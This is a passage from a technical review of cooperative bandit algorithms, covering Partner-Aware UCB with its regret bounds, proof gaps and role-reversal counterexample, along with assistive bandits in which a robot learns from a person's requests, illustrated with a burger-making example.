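which for the burger matrix and 10,000 rounds is about 1,370, compared with 801 for a single controller. For larger graphs, they assume that the reward is a weighted average of separate parts. Each part depends on its own group of agents, and within a group every agent sees all the earlier choices. The regret is then of order √(MT), where M is the number of joint actions in the largest group.

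The proof fails to establish these bounds because the first mover has no enlarged bonus. In each round, the proof applies the second mover's guarantee to whichever first move would currently get the second mover's worst response, as if the first mover had made that move. But the guarantee covers only moves the first mover actually makes. In the four-topping example, the person learns nothing about patties while the robot keeps choosing cheese.

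Östman and colleagues also simulated a planner who sets tax rates and three workers who respond in turn, with 243 joint actions. Over 100 runs, the agents eventually settled on a good joint action, and their average regret stayed well below the stated bound. An ordinary first mover can succeed on some tasks, but a designer who wants a guarantee should use the enlarged bonus.

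## Following a partner whose policy is unknown

When both partners must place their ingredients at the same time, the robot cannot wait to see whether the person picks up the patty or the cheese. It has to predict the person's choice and pick a topping to suit it. Bıyık and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, Partner-Aware UCB, which bases the robot's prediction on what the person did in the last few rounds.

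Some more elaborate predictors model what the partner believes, including what it believes about the robot, and others learn a compact representation of the partner's behaviour from data. Bıyık and colleagues object that reasoning about beliefs soon requires too much computation as the number of agents grows, and that learned representations do not guarantee coordination. Counting recent choices takes little computation and is simple enough for a mathematical analysis of regret.

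### How the leader and the follower choose

The algorithm makes the agent that registers more of the successes the leader and its partner the follower. In the burger task, the person leads because they register every success, while the robot registers half.

The leader runs naive UCB and so chooses as if the follower will comply. The follower chooses in three steps:

1. It draws one of the leader's last W choices at random and predicts that the leader will repeat it. If W = 4 and the person placed a patty in three of the last four rounds, the robot predicts a patty with probability 3/4. In the first round, it treats all the leader's actions as equally likely.
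2. It computes its own index, with the same formula as in naive UCB, for each burger in the predicted row, and places the topping with the highest index.
3. It sees what the leader placed and adds the result to its record for the burger they actually made.

Only one agent predicts its partner's choice, because if both do, they can keep switching at the same time and fail to coordinate. Suppose the team has just made patty with lettuce, and each partner expects the other to repeat its choice. The person switches to cheese to suit the lettuce, the robot switches to tomato to suit the patty, and they make cheese with tomato. In the next round both switch back, and they alternate between the two worst burgers for as long as both keep predicting this way.

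### Eight rounds on the burger matrix

The table starts from the records that led to the earlier deadlock, after five burgers of each kind. The person now leads and the robot follows with W = 1, so it expects the person to repeat their last choice. The bonus is again about 0.6/√n, and the last warm-up burger was cheese with lettuce.

| Round | Person's highest index | Person places | Robot predicts | Robot's indices in that row: tomato, lettuce | Robot places | Result |
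|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.07 for (0,0) | patty | cheese | 0.27, **0.67** | lettuce | failure |
| 22 | 1.07 for (0,0) | patty | patty | **0.47**, 0.41 | tomato | success, registered by both |
| 23 | 1.08 for (0,0) | patty | patty | **0.58**, 0.41 | tomato | failure |
| 24 | 0.94 for (0,0) | patty | patty | **0.51**, 0.41 | tomato | failure |
| 25 | 0.87 for (1,1) | cheese | patty | **0.46**, 0.41 | tomato | failure |
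| 26 | 0.87 for (1,1) | cheese | cheese | 0.24, **0.67** | lettuce | failure |
| 27 | 0.84 for (0,0) | patty | cheese | 0.24, **0.58** | lettuce | failure |
| 28 | 0.84 for (0,0) | patty | patty | **0.46**, 0.37 | tomato | success |

In round 21 the robot predicts wrongly, and the team makes the same burger as in the deadlock. In round 22 the robot expects a patty and compares only the two burgers that have one. Its high index for cheese with lettuce no longer affects its choice, so it places the tomato and the team makes the burger the person wanted.

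Two failures then lower the person's index for patty with tomato, and the person switches to cheese in round 25. The robot still expects a patty, so they make cheese with tomato. A round later the robot expects cheese, and they make cheese with lettuce. The switch back to the patty in round 27 also causes one mismatched round. In eight rounds, the team has made five burgers of the two kinds that the partners wanted but never made during the deadlock.

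### The window and the repetition

The window W determines how quickly the follower adapts. After the leader switches permanently, the follower predicts wrongly for an average of (W + 1)/2 rounds, which is one round for W = 1 and 13 for W = 25. As this suggests, Bıyık and colleagues found that W = 1 gave less regret than longer windows in simulations with a UCB leader.

They nevertheless use longer windows in most of their other tests, because people may decide based only on recent events and a longer memory could make the follower more robust. A longer memory does help when the partner alternates between patty and cheese. A robot with W = 1 then predicts wrongly every time, while one with W = 2 is right half the time.

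However, a longer window doesn't average out random slips. Suppose the person places a patty in 90% of rounds and cheese in the rest, independently. The robot predicts by drawing a single past choice instead of taking the most common one, so it is wrong in 18% of rounds whatever W is. A robot that always predicted a patty would be wrong in only 10%.

The algorithm's other parameter, L, is the number of rounds for which the leader repeats each choice. With L = 2, the leader makes a new choice in each odd-numbered round and repeats it in the next round. A robot with W = 1 then predicts the leader's choice correctly in every even-numbered round. Bıyık and colleagues' proof relies on these correct predictions, so their theorem assumes L = 2 and W = 1. They note that the theorem could cover longer windows if L is greater than W/2 + 1 rounded down. With W = 25, the leader would have to repeat every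 choice for at least 14 rounds.

In practice they set L = 1, so that the leader does not waste rounds on repetition and a person in that role can choose freely. Their simulations showed no significant difference between values of L, probably because a UCB leader repeats itself anyway when it doesn't get the burger it wants. As in the deadlock, the result of the unwanted burger cannot move the leader's highest index to another row. The table above would be the same with L = 1 and L = 2.

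This reasoning depends on the leader using UCB with a fixed δ. A robot with W = 1 would be one step behind a person who gives up on the patty as soon as the robot fails to cooperate.

### The regret bound

Suppose the leader has A actions, which are the rows of the matrix, and the follower has B actions, which are the columns. Theorem 1 of Bıyık and colleagues states that with δ = 1/T², L = 2 and W = 1, the regret in registered successes is at most

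(p_max + p_min) · Δ_max · [ Σ 16 ln T / (p_max² Δᵢ²) + Σ 16 ln T / (p_max² Δᵢⱼ²) + 3AB/2 ].

Here p_max and p_min are the higher and lower reward observability, and Δ_max is the gap between the best joint action and the worst. The first sum covers the inferior rows, and Δᵢ is the gap between the best joint action overall and the best one in row i. The second sum covers the inferior columns within every row, and Δᵢⱼ is the gap between the best joint action in row i and joint action (i,j). The theorem also holds, with a different factor in front, if the team's reward is another weighted combination of what the two agents register.

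The first sum measures how hard it is for the leader to find the best row, and the second how hard it is for the follower to find the best column in each row. The follower relies on its own records to find these columns, so its own observability should appear in the second sum. It does in the proof, where Bıyık and colleagues use p_min² to choose the number of trials for each inferior column. But the theorem has p_max² in both sums, both in the extended version of the paper and in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2022.

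For the burger matrix with p = 1 and p = 0.5, the correction doubles the bound:

| What the team has to learn | Gap | Term in the stated theorem | Term in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best patty burger beats the best cheese burger | 0.2 | 400 ln T | 400 ln T |
| Tomato beats lettuce on a patty | 0.4 | 100 ln T | 400 ln T |
| Lettuce beats tomato on cheese | 0.4 | 100 ln T | 400 ln T |
| Sum, multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 | | 540 ln T | 1,080 ln T |

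A constant of 5.4 is added in both cases. The smaller bound cannot be right in general. If the robot registered nothing at all, every burger would have a recorded average of zero, and the robot would place tomato and lettuce about equally often. Even if the person always placed a patty, the team would satisfy 60% of customers instead of 80%. In 100,000 rounds, it would lose about 10,000 registered successes, while the stated theorem limits the loss to about 4,150. With p_min in the second sum, the bound becomes infinite when the follower sees nothing.

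Neither bound is very informative for short runs. The worst burger's success probability is 0.6 lower than the best's, and the agents register 75% of successes on average, so no team can lose more than 0.45 registered successes per round, or 0.45T over T rounds. The stated bound falls below this limit only after about 11,200 rounds, and the corrected one only after about 24,200, which would take about ten 40-hour weeks at one burger a minute.

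### How the proof works

The proof considers only runs in which the agents' records are not badly misleading. This means that the index of an important burger never falls below that burger's recorded success rate, and that after a set number of trials the index of an inferior burger is below the rate of the better burger it competes with. The probability that either condition fails is of order 1/T, so this adds only a constant to the regret.

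Lemma 1 concerns the follower. In even-numbered rounds it predicts the row correctly, so it faces an ordinary bandit with B arms in that row. By the standard UCB argument, it stops choosing an inferior column once the team has made that burger

16 ln T / (p_min² Δᵢⱼ²)

times. In a run of 10,000 rounds, this is about 3,700 patties with lettuce.

By Lemma 2, once the team has tried every burger in an inferior row often enough, the leader's index for each of them is below its index for the best burger, so the leader has no further reason to choose that row. The proof doubles the number of trials to allow for wrong predictions in odd-numbered rounds. It then assigns every inferior burger the largest possible loss, Δ_max, although most mistakes lose less reward. Adding the limits for all rows and columns gives the bound.

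The proof has a gap between its two lemmas. Lemma 1 gives an upper bound on how many times the follower chooses an inferior column, but the proof of Lemma 2 assumes that the follower reaches this bound. The follower may stop much earlier, leaving the leader with few results for that burger. The burger's bonus then stays large, and the leader may keep choosing the row to try to get a burger that the follower has already rejected.

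In the burger task with the intended roles, this does little harm. Suppose the team keeps making cheese burgers. The robot's recorded rates are 0.3 with lettuce and 0.1 with tomato, so it stops adding tomato when the bonus for cheese with tomato has shrunk to about 0.2. The person has the same bonus for that burger and a recorded rate of 0.2, which gives an index of 0.4. This is far below the 0.8 of patty with tomato, so the person goes back to patties.

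More generally, if noise is ignored, a leader that sees at least as well as the follower ranks the rows correctly. The follower needs more evidence than the leader to reject a column, so by the time the follower stops making a burger, the leader's index for it is no higher than for the best burger in the same row. With noise, a lucky streak could leave the leader with an inflated average for a burger that the follower no longer makes. The proof does not bound the probability of this, and the risk is greatest when the agents see almost equally well and the best burgers in two rows have similar success rates.

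### What happens if the roles are reversed

If nobody knows which agent sees better, Bıyık and colleagues suggest assigning the roles at random. They state in a footnote that Theorem 1 then still holds with p_min in place of p_max in the denominators. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this claim is wrong for some tasks.

Suppose the leader registers half of the successes and the follower registers all of them. The success rates are:

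| | Follower plays 0 | Follower plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays 0** | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Leader plays 1** | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The best joint action is (0,0), and row 0 is better than row 1 whichever column the follower plays. Both agents use the same exploration constant and see each other's past choices, so they have the same count and bonus for every cell.

In row 1, the follower soon finds that column 1 is poor. It stops playing (1,1) when the bonus for that cell falls to 0.5, because the cell's index is then 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, no higher than the rate of (1,0). The leader has recorded an average of only 0.05 for (1,1), but it adds the same bonus of 0.5, so its index for the cell is 0.55. In row 0, the two columns are almost equally good, so the follower has to keep trying column 1 until the bonus for (0,1) falls to 0.1. The leader's index for (0,1) is then 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45.

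The next table shows the values that the indices approach if the team plays each row for a long time:

| Joint action | Success rate | Bonus | Follower's index | Leader's average | Leader's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0,1) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | **0.45** |
| (1,0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (1,1) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | **0.55** |

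The leader prefers row 1 because (1,1) has the highest index, although it is the worst joint action. The follower will not play column 1, so the team plays (1,0) round after round. The index for (1,1) therefore never falls, and the leader never switches rows. As in the deadlock between naive agents, one agent keeps aiming for a joint action that the team never plays.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. When the follower sees better than the leader, the leader's highest index in a row approaches

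p_F × (best rate in the row) − (p_F − p_L) × (worst rate in the row),

where p_F and p_L are the observabilities of the follower and the leader. For the two rows above, this is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 and 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A row becomes more attractive to the leader as its worst cell gets worse, because the follower abandons a very poor cell sooner and leaves the leader more uncertain about it.

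With c = 2, the exploration constant used in the proof, the team spends about 8,200 of the first 10,000 rounds in row 1 and loses about 1,740 successes. In a run of a million rounds, it plays row 0 only about 6,000 times and loses about 199,000 successes, so its regret grows linearly. These figures ignore noise and the few rounds in which the follower predicts the wrong row. Noise is unlikely to change the result. The team has played (1,1) more than 100 times in either run, so chance shifts the leader's average for (1,1), relative to the follower's, by only about 0.02, while the two rows differ by 0.10.

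If the agents drew their roles at random, half of all teams would have this problem. The average loss over ten million rounds would be about 750,000 registered successes, compared with the footnote's bound of about 140,000. With the intended roles, the leader would choose correctly because its highest indices for the two rows would approach 0.8 and 0.6.

The error would not have shown up in the burger matrix. If the robot led with p = 0.5 and the person followed with p = 1, the formula would give 0.7 for tomato and 0.4 for lettuce, the right order. A designer who cannot tell in advance which agent sees better should therefore measure it instead of drawing lots, for instance by having both record a few hundred of the same results. If the robot has the better sensors, the algorithm requires the person to follow the robot's lead.

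The first mover in sequential play avoids this problem because it keeps only one average for each row, so a burger its partner has rejected cannot attract it. The leader here is misled because its partner has stopped exploring, whereas in Donahue and colleagues' example the partner's continued exploration misleads the first mover.

### Simulations

Bıyık and colleagues averaged their simulation results over 100 runs. Unless they were varying these settings, each agent had two actions, one agent saw all the successes and the other saw half of them, and the exploration constant was c = 0.025. After comparing values of L and W, they mostly used L = 1 and W = 25.

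The main comparison used the burger matrix and matrices with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. In both cases, Partner-Aware UCB had sublinear regret, while naive UCB and naive Thompson sampling had linear regret. In a longer simulation with random success rates, Partner-Aware UCB also did much better than very naive UCB, in which agents ignore each other completely. A follower can also be paired with rules other than UCB, and preliminary results with Thompson sampling showed a large improvement over the naive version.

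The remaining simulations tested how far this result extends:

| What varied | Values | Result for Partner-Aware UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's observability | 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | Sublinear regret in every case |
| Follower's observability | 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Sublinear regret in every case |
| Actions per agent | 2, 3 and 4, with as many local optima as actions | Sublinear regret, higher with more actions |
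| Actions per agent | 30, with random success rates | Sublinear regret |
| Number of agents | 2, 3 and 4, with two actions each | Sublinear regret in every case |
| Type of reward | Normally distributed, with extra noise for each agent | Sublinear regret, lower than naive UCB |
| Leader's rule | Knowledge gradient | Linear regret for every W tested |

With 30 actions each, the agents face 900 joint actions. In the simulation with normally distributed rewards, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 for the follower and 0.1 for the other agent. Unlike silent misses, this noise doesn't shrink the gaps between average rewards, so the result suggests that the method also works for other differences in what the agents see.

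For more than two agents, Bıyık and colleagues order the agents by observability. Each agent predicts those above it and leads those below it, so the agent that sees best predicts nobody and the last agent predicts everyone else. Suppose a second robot adds a sauce to each burger and sees even less than the first. The first robot predicts the person's choice, and the second predicts both the person's choice and the first robot's. If both robots predicted only the person, they would still have to coordinate with each other and could deadlock.

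Agents later in the order have to predict more actions, so they are more likely to get at least one wrong. If each prediction is correct 90% of the time and errors are independent, the last of four agents gets all three predictions right in 73% of rounds. The simulations with N agents used observabilities of 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, so the last of four agents saw a quarter of the successes. Regret was still sublinear, but no theorem covers more than two agents.

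The theorem doesn't cover most of the two-agent simulations either. They use L = 1 and W = 25 instead of L = 2 and W = 1, and c = 0.025 instead of the proof's c = 2, which makes the bonus about one-ninth as large. For a given number of trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an index is too low to T^(−4c). At 10,000 rounds, this bound is 10⁻³² for c = 2 but about 0.4 for c = 0.025. The smaller constant greatly reduces exploration in short runs, but the guarantee no longer applies. Sublinear regret over a limited number of rounds also doesn't establish that regret grows only logarithmically.

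In all the successful simulations, the leader explores as the algorithm prescribes. To test a different partner, Bıyık and colleagues replaced the leader with a knowledge-gradient agent, which earlier research had found to resemble human choices. This agent acts as if it could choose freely for one more trial and then had to stay with the option it thinks best forever. It values a trial by the reward it expects from that trial and by how much the result might improve its final choice.

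This can make it give up too soon. Suppose it starts from a uniform distribution over each burger's success rate, as in the earlier example of Thompson sampling. It has made cheese with lettuce 100 times with 60 successes, so its estimate is 0.60. It has made patty with tomato four times with one success, so its estimate is 2/6, or 0.33. Another success would raise this to only 3/7, or 0.43. Since one more trial cannot change its favourite, it does not try patty with tomato again. Yet even a burger with a true success rate of 0.8 has at most one success in four trials about 3% of the time.

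Bıyık and colleagues attribute the linear regret to this weakness of the knowledge gradient. In the example, the robot cannot correct it because it does not control the row. The longest window, W = 25, gave the lowest regret here, whereas W = 1 had been best with a UCB leader. This is some evidence that a longer memory helps with partners who do not follow the algorithm.

### Later work

Sadigh's keynote talk, *Theory and Practice of Partner-Aware Algorithms in Multi-Agent Coordination*, presented the bandit model alongside research in which a robot learns a representation of its partner's strategy and uses it to influence the partner. One aim of that research is to keep the partner's strategy stable so that it is easier to learn. In Partner-Aware UCB, the follower adapts to the leader without trying to stabilize the leader's strategy, and the leader doesn't consider how predictable its choices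 are.

Few later papers seem to have built on the algorithm itself. Östman and colleagues cite it as a reason to study rewards that depend on several agents, but in their model the agents move in turn and all receive the same reward. Most research on simultaneous play still assumes that agents agree on a plan in advance. Feng and colleagues made this assumption in August 2026, as did *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, whose agents may also agree on shared random numbers.

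A Partner-Aware follower does not need to know the leader's rule or share an order of burgers or a tie-breaking rule with the leader. But the regret theorem assumes that the leader runs UCB with a particular bonus and repeats each choice. Two robots that can agree on a plan may therefore be better off with mUCB-Intervals, which should work even if they do not know which of them sees better, according to the informal argument given earlier.

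## Helping a person when the robot never sees the reward

A robot that follows its partner with Partner-Aware UCB still has to observe some successes. In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the robot observes none and can learn only from the choices of a person who may still be learning what works.

### The assistive bandit

In each round, the person proposes an arm, much like someone operating the robot by remote control. The robot sees the proposal and decides which arm to pull, and the person then sees that choice and the resulting reward. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tidies a desk for an owner who is still trying out different layouts.

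In the burger shop, the robot now makes the whole burger. The person asks for one of the four kinds, the robot makes that kind or another, and only the person learns whether the customer was satisfied. The success rates are still 0.8 for patty with tomato, 0.6 for cheese with lettuce, 0.4 for patty with lettuce and 0.2 for cheese with tomato. The reward depends only on what the robot makes, so they can no longer produce a burger that neither wanted. The difficulty is that the robot makes the final choice without seeing any of the results.

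The robot can always do as well as the person would alone if it makes whatever the person asks for. If the person has to learn the success rates, the team's regret still grows at least logarithmically, as in any team bandit.

### A person who knows and a person who is learning

Suppose first that the person knows the best burger but sometimes asks for another by mistake. If the requests are independent of one another, the robot can simply make the burger that the person has requested most often so far. Proposition 1 of Chan and colleagues states that the team's expected regret then never exceeds

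Σ Δᵢ / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the inferior burgers, f* is the probability that the person requests the best burger, and fᵢ is the probability that they request burger i. The number of rounds does not appear, so the regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play. If the person requests patty with tomato 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, the team loses fewer than two successes in total. Even with 40% and 20%, the limit is only 35.

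Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that the person knows what they want and makes random mistakes. When someone is still learning what they want, one unlucky result can affect every later request, so their mistakes are not random in the same way.

According to Proposition 3, copying the person's most frequent request still works if the person requests the best arm most often. The team is then consistent, meaning its average loss per round falls to zero. But Proposition 4 shows that a person who is still learning may never come to request the best arm most often. The proof uses a greedy learner, who always requests the arm with the best average so far. There are two arms, and the person already knows the value of one.

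For example, suppose the person knows that cheese with lettuce succeeds at a rate of 0.6, while patty with tomato is new. They ask for the new burger first. If it fails, which happens with probability 0.2, its average is zero, so they ask for cheese with lettuce next, and the two burgers have one request each. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of cheese with lettuce, the person learns nothing more about the new burger and never asks for it again. If the robot makes the new burger once more, its average rises to at most one half, which is still below 0.6. The person again asks for cheese with lettuce, which now has the most requests, and the robot makes it in every later round. At least a fifth of teams get stuck in this way, so teams lose an average of at least 0.04 successes per round.

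A greedy person can also get stuck when choosing alone. The robot could help by making the new burger again without being asked, but the copying rule gives it no reason to.

Proposition 2 describes a robot that does this. It sets aside some rounds for trying each arm. The rate of these trials falls towards zero, but they never stop. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm that the person has requested most often. If the person requests the arm with the best average more often than any other, the team is consistent. The scheduled trials correct the person's early bad luck, and the majority rule filters out their random mistakes. However, the robot can be slow to respond when the person's preference changes. If the person asks for something else for 200 rounds before coming to prefer patty with tomato, the most requested arm changes only after about 400 rounds.

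### A person who reveals every reward

Consistency allows regret to grow almost as fast as T. To do better, the robot needs to know more about the results, which some people reveal unintentionally. Someone who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" requests the last arm again if it succeeded and a random different one if it failed.

Alone, this person leaves even the best burger, patty with tomato, after every failure. In the long run they make it only 48% of the time, and they make the other three 24%, 16% and 12% of the time. Compared with always making the best burger, they lose about 0.18 successes per round, or 1,840 in 10,000 rounds, and they never improve.

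With a robot, each request reports the previous result. A request for the burger that the robot has just made means that it succeeded, and any other request means that it failed. The robot can therefore run any one-agent algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. In the following six rounds, it uses UCB1:

| Round | Person requests | Robot infers about the last burger | Robot makes | Result, seen only by the person |
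|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheese, tomato | nothing yet | patty, tomato | success |
| 2 | patty, tomato | success | patty, lettuce | failure |
| 3 | cheese, lettuce | failure | cheese, tomato | failure |
| 4 | patty, tomato | failure | cheese, lettuce | success |
| 5 | cheese, lettuce | success | patty, tomato | failure |
| 6 | cheese, tomato | failure | cheese, lettuce | success |

The robot first makes each burger once, whatever the person requests. Before round 5, it has inferred one success each for patty with tomato and cheese with lettuce, and it breaks the tie in favour of the first. That burger fails, so the person picks another at random and asks for cheese with tomato. The robot learns from this request that patty with tomato failed, but it does not treat the request as evidence that the person wants cheese with tomato. In its own records, cheese with lettuce now has an index of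 2.79 and no other burger exceeds 1.80, so it makes cheese with lettuce.

Proposition 5 states that, for success-or-failure arms, a robot with a win-stay, lose-shift partner can achieve the best regret that any single agent could achieve. A person who is poor at the task can therefore be an excellent partner. In the four-burger example, the UCB1 guarantee limits the loss to about 680 successes in 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,840 for the person alone, and better algorithms lose far less.

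The robot has to know that the person follows this rule, but the person does not have to follow it perfectly. Suppose they do the opposite in 10% of rounds. A burger with success rate μ then appears to succeed at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8μ, so the ranking of the burgers stays the same. The robot does need about 1.6 times as many pulls (1/0.8²), by the inverse-square rule that Gajane and colleagues found for misrecorded results.

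Favouritism does more harm. Suppose the person always switches after a failure, except that they sometimes choose cheese with lettuce again after it fails because they like it themselves. If they do this after half of its failures, this burger appears to succeed at a rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as patty with tomato. If they do it after more than half, the robot will prefer the worse burger, and more data will not correct the mistake.

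### How much the requests must reveal

Win-stay, lose-shift is only one way to pass on the results. Chan and colleagues point out that a person could also request arm 1 after every success and arm 0 after every failure. This rule would make no sense for someone choosing burgers without a robot, but the robot would still know every result from the requests.

They compare how much different people reveal using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. Naming the best of four burgers takes two bits if each is equally likely to be the best.

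Proposition 6 concerns a robot that chooses a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t). If each of N arms is equally likely to be the best, the requests up to that round must carry at least

(1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

bits about which arm is best. For four burgers and an error rate of 10%, this comes to 0.8 bits. The true minimum is higher because the proof rounds one term up to a whole bit. Without the rounding, the requirement is 1.37 bits. The rounding also makes the stated bound useless for two arms, where it is never positive, although the exact calculation still requires about half a bit for an error rate of 10%.

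Information about the rewards must pass from the results to the person and then from the person to the robot, and it can be lost at either step. A person cannot report on a burger that nobody has made, so the robot must make sure each kind is tried enough times. A robot that always pulls the arm it thinks is best will not achieve logarithmic regret, however clearly the person communicates.

The second step explains why good learners can be hard to help. Suppose a greedy person has seen patty with tomato succeed 60 times out of 80, well ahead of the other options. They will request it again whether the next one succeeds or fails, so the robot learns nothing about that result from the request. A win-stay, lose-shift person would repeat the request only after a success, so the robot would learn the result. Ignoring a single failure is sensible for someone working alone, but it keeps the robot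 uninformed.

### Simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with four arms and 50 rounds, drawing each arm's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that chose at random would lose an average of 15 successes in this task. They simulated six kinds of people:

- an epsilon-greedy person, who requests the arm with the best average 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise
- a win-stay, lose-shift person
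- a person who uses Thompson sampling
- a person who uses the upper credible limit, a relative of UCB with some randomness that earlier researchers proposed as a model of human choice
- a person who uses the Gittins index, the optimal rule for an endless task in which later rewards count for less
- an epsilon-optimal person, who knows the best arm and requests it 90% of the time, choosing at random otherwise.

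For each kind of person, the researchers trained a neural network to act as the robot. In each round, the network receives the last arm pulled and the person's new request, and it outputs a probability for each arm. The training program used the simulated rewards to improve the network, but the network never received them as input. Each network trained on 25 million rounds. The results are averages over 100,000 runs.

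When the robot had trained with the right kind of person, it helped all four learners whose own rules are suboptimal. The win-stay, lose-shift person gained the most, with regret falling from about 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best policy without a robot. The person using the Gittins index did slightly worse with the robot's help. This loss comes from imperfect training, since a perfect robot could have avoided doing harm by copying every request.

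One test of the information bound measured how much each simulated person's first five requests revealed about the best arm. The simulated people included less random versions of the epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling policies. The correlation between information and the team's regret was −0.82, so teams whose human member revealed more tended to have lower regret. Within both families, the less random people were generally easier to help. The correlation covers only about a dozen artificial policies, but it agrees with the theory.

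### Assuming the wrong kind of person

In practice, a designer does not know how a person learns. Chan and colleagues therefore paired every trained robot with every simulated person. The table shows how many successes the person gained or lost from the robot's help over 50 rounds. Each row is a robot, named after the kind of person it trained with, and each column is the simulated person it helped. Bold marks the best result for each person.

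| Robot trained with | Epsilon-greedy person | Win-stay, lose-shift person | Thompson sampling person | Upper credible limit person | Gittins index person | Epsilon-optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | **2.13** | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.60 | **3.75** | **0.66** | −1.19 | **−0.28** | 1.17 |
| Thompson sampling | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **2.51** | −0.77 | 1.24 |
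| Upper credible limit | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| Epsilon-optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | **1.46** |

In the last row, the robot treats a learner as someone who already knows what they want. Four of the five learners would have done better without the robot. The epsilon-greedy person lost 3.95 successes, more than anyone else in the table.

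The safest choice was to train the robot for an epsilon-greedy person. That robot helped everyone except the person who used the Gittins index, whom no robot helped. When paired with people who used a strategy it wasn't trained for, it still gained an average of 0.44 successes, compared with a gain of 0.32 for the robot trained for Thompson sampling and a loss of 0.05 for the one trained for win-stay, lose-shift.

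Chan and colleagues do not explain this result, but a plausible reason is that the robot trained with an epsilon-greedy person has learned that a request usually names the arm with the best results so far, and that about one in ten requests means little. This is roughly true of the other learners too. The robot trained for win-stay, lose-shift treats every switch as proof that the previous pull failed, which is a serious mistake if the person switched out of curiosity. A person who follows the Gittins index chooses almost nothing at random, so a robot trained with one may read an exact meaning into requests that have none.

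The evidence for this choice is limited to six simulated people and one training run for each robot. Training quality also varies. In three columns of the table, a robot trained for a different person did slightly better than the one trained for the actual person, which could not happen if every robot played its best response. The epsilon-greedy person gained only from the robot with the right model. If a designer has data on how real users choose, those data are a better guide than this table.

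### Taking turns and stepping in

The results so far depend on the robot being able to overrule a request. Chan and colleagues also simulated two arrangements in which the person pulls arms directly. In the turn-taking version, the person and the robot alternate. In the pre-emptive version, the robot decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one.

In both versions, the robot reduced regret for people who followed the epsilon-greedy, upper credible limit or win-stay, lose-shift strategy. A robot that treated them as already informed was again worse than no robot in almost every case. But win-stay, lose-shift is less attractive here, because the person now has to carry out the choices that convey the results.

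Suppose the robot in the burger shop already knows that patty with tomato is best and makes it on every turn. One in five of these burgers fails, and the person then makes one of the other three kinds, which succeed at an average rate of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The person therefore loses an average of 0.08 successes per turn, or 0.04 per round overall, so regret grows linearly even with a perfectly informed robot.

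In the pre-emptive version, the robot can take over once it knows enough. The trained robots usually went through three phases. They first tried the arms evenly so that the person could learn about all of them, then let the person choose and observed those choices, and finally pulled the arm that the person seemed to prefer. A robot trained with someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first phase.

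*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) found a similar pattern in robots that physically assist a person with a movement. When the robot planned with a model of how the person learns, it put in more effort early on to correct their understanding. It then had to assist less, and the total cost of the task fell.

### A person who avoids risk

A robot that learns from a person's choices may also learn their biases. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, consider someone who judges rewards according to cumulative prospect theory. In this theory, people feel losses more strongly than gains, notice less difference between two large amounts than between two small ones, and overestimate small probabilities.

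Suppose one burger always earns a tip of 36 cents, while another earns 100 cents half the time and nothing otherwise. The second earns more on average, at 50 cents. But if the person values each tip at its square root, the first burger is worth 6 to them and the second is worth 5 on average. The person will settle on the first burger, and a robot that relies on their choices will also favor it.

To correct this, Koller and colleagues give the robot slightly more information. The robot sees which kind of reward each pull produced, such as "no tip", "small tip" or "large tip", but not how much each kind is worth, so it knows how often each arm produces each kind. It searches for values that would explain as many of the person's past choices as possible, given the person's bias. Then it removes the bias from these values and pulls the arm with the highest average value.

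They tested this robot on two bandits with two arms each, in 300 runs of 300 rounds. The simulated person used a version of UCB with the bias built in, and the robot knew the exact strength of the bias.

| Average total reward | Unbiased UCB | Biased person alone | Biased person with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskier arm is better | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
| The safer arm is better | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

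When the riskier arm was better, the robot closed only about 12% of the gap between the biased person and unbiased UCB, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the bias was an advantage, and the robot removed part of that advantage. In both cases, the robot moved the team's reward about 2 units towards the unbiased level. These results only weakly support the method, especially since a real robot would also have to estimate the bias.

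### Inferring the rewards by watching

A robot only needs to know how the burgers rank to choose the best one. It needs the actual rates if, for instance, tomatoes become expensive and it has to decide whether a patty with tomato is still worth making. Chan and colleagues use the term "inverse bandit" for the problem of recovering the rewards from a learner's choices alone, where the robot watches and does not intervene.

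In simulations of how much an observer can learn from five choices, an observer who knew that the person followed win-stay, lose-shift ended with about 2.6 times its initial probability density on the true success rates. An observer who knew that the person used Thompson sampling learned almost nothing. Observers who assumed that the person already knew the best arm did worse than correctly informed observers with all five learners, and with three of them their estimates were worse after watching than before.

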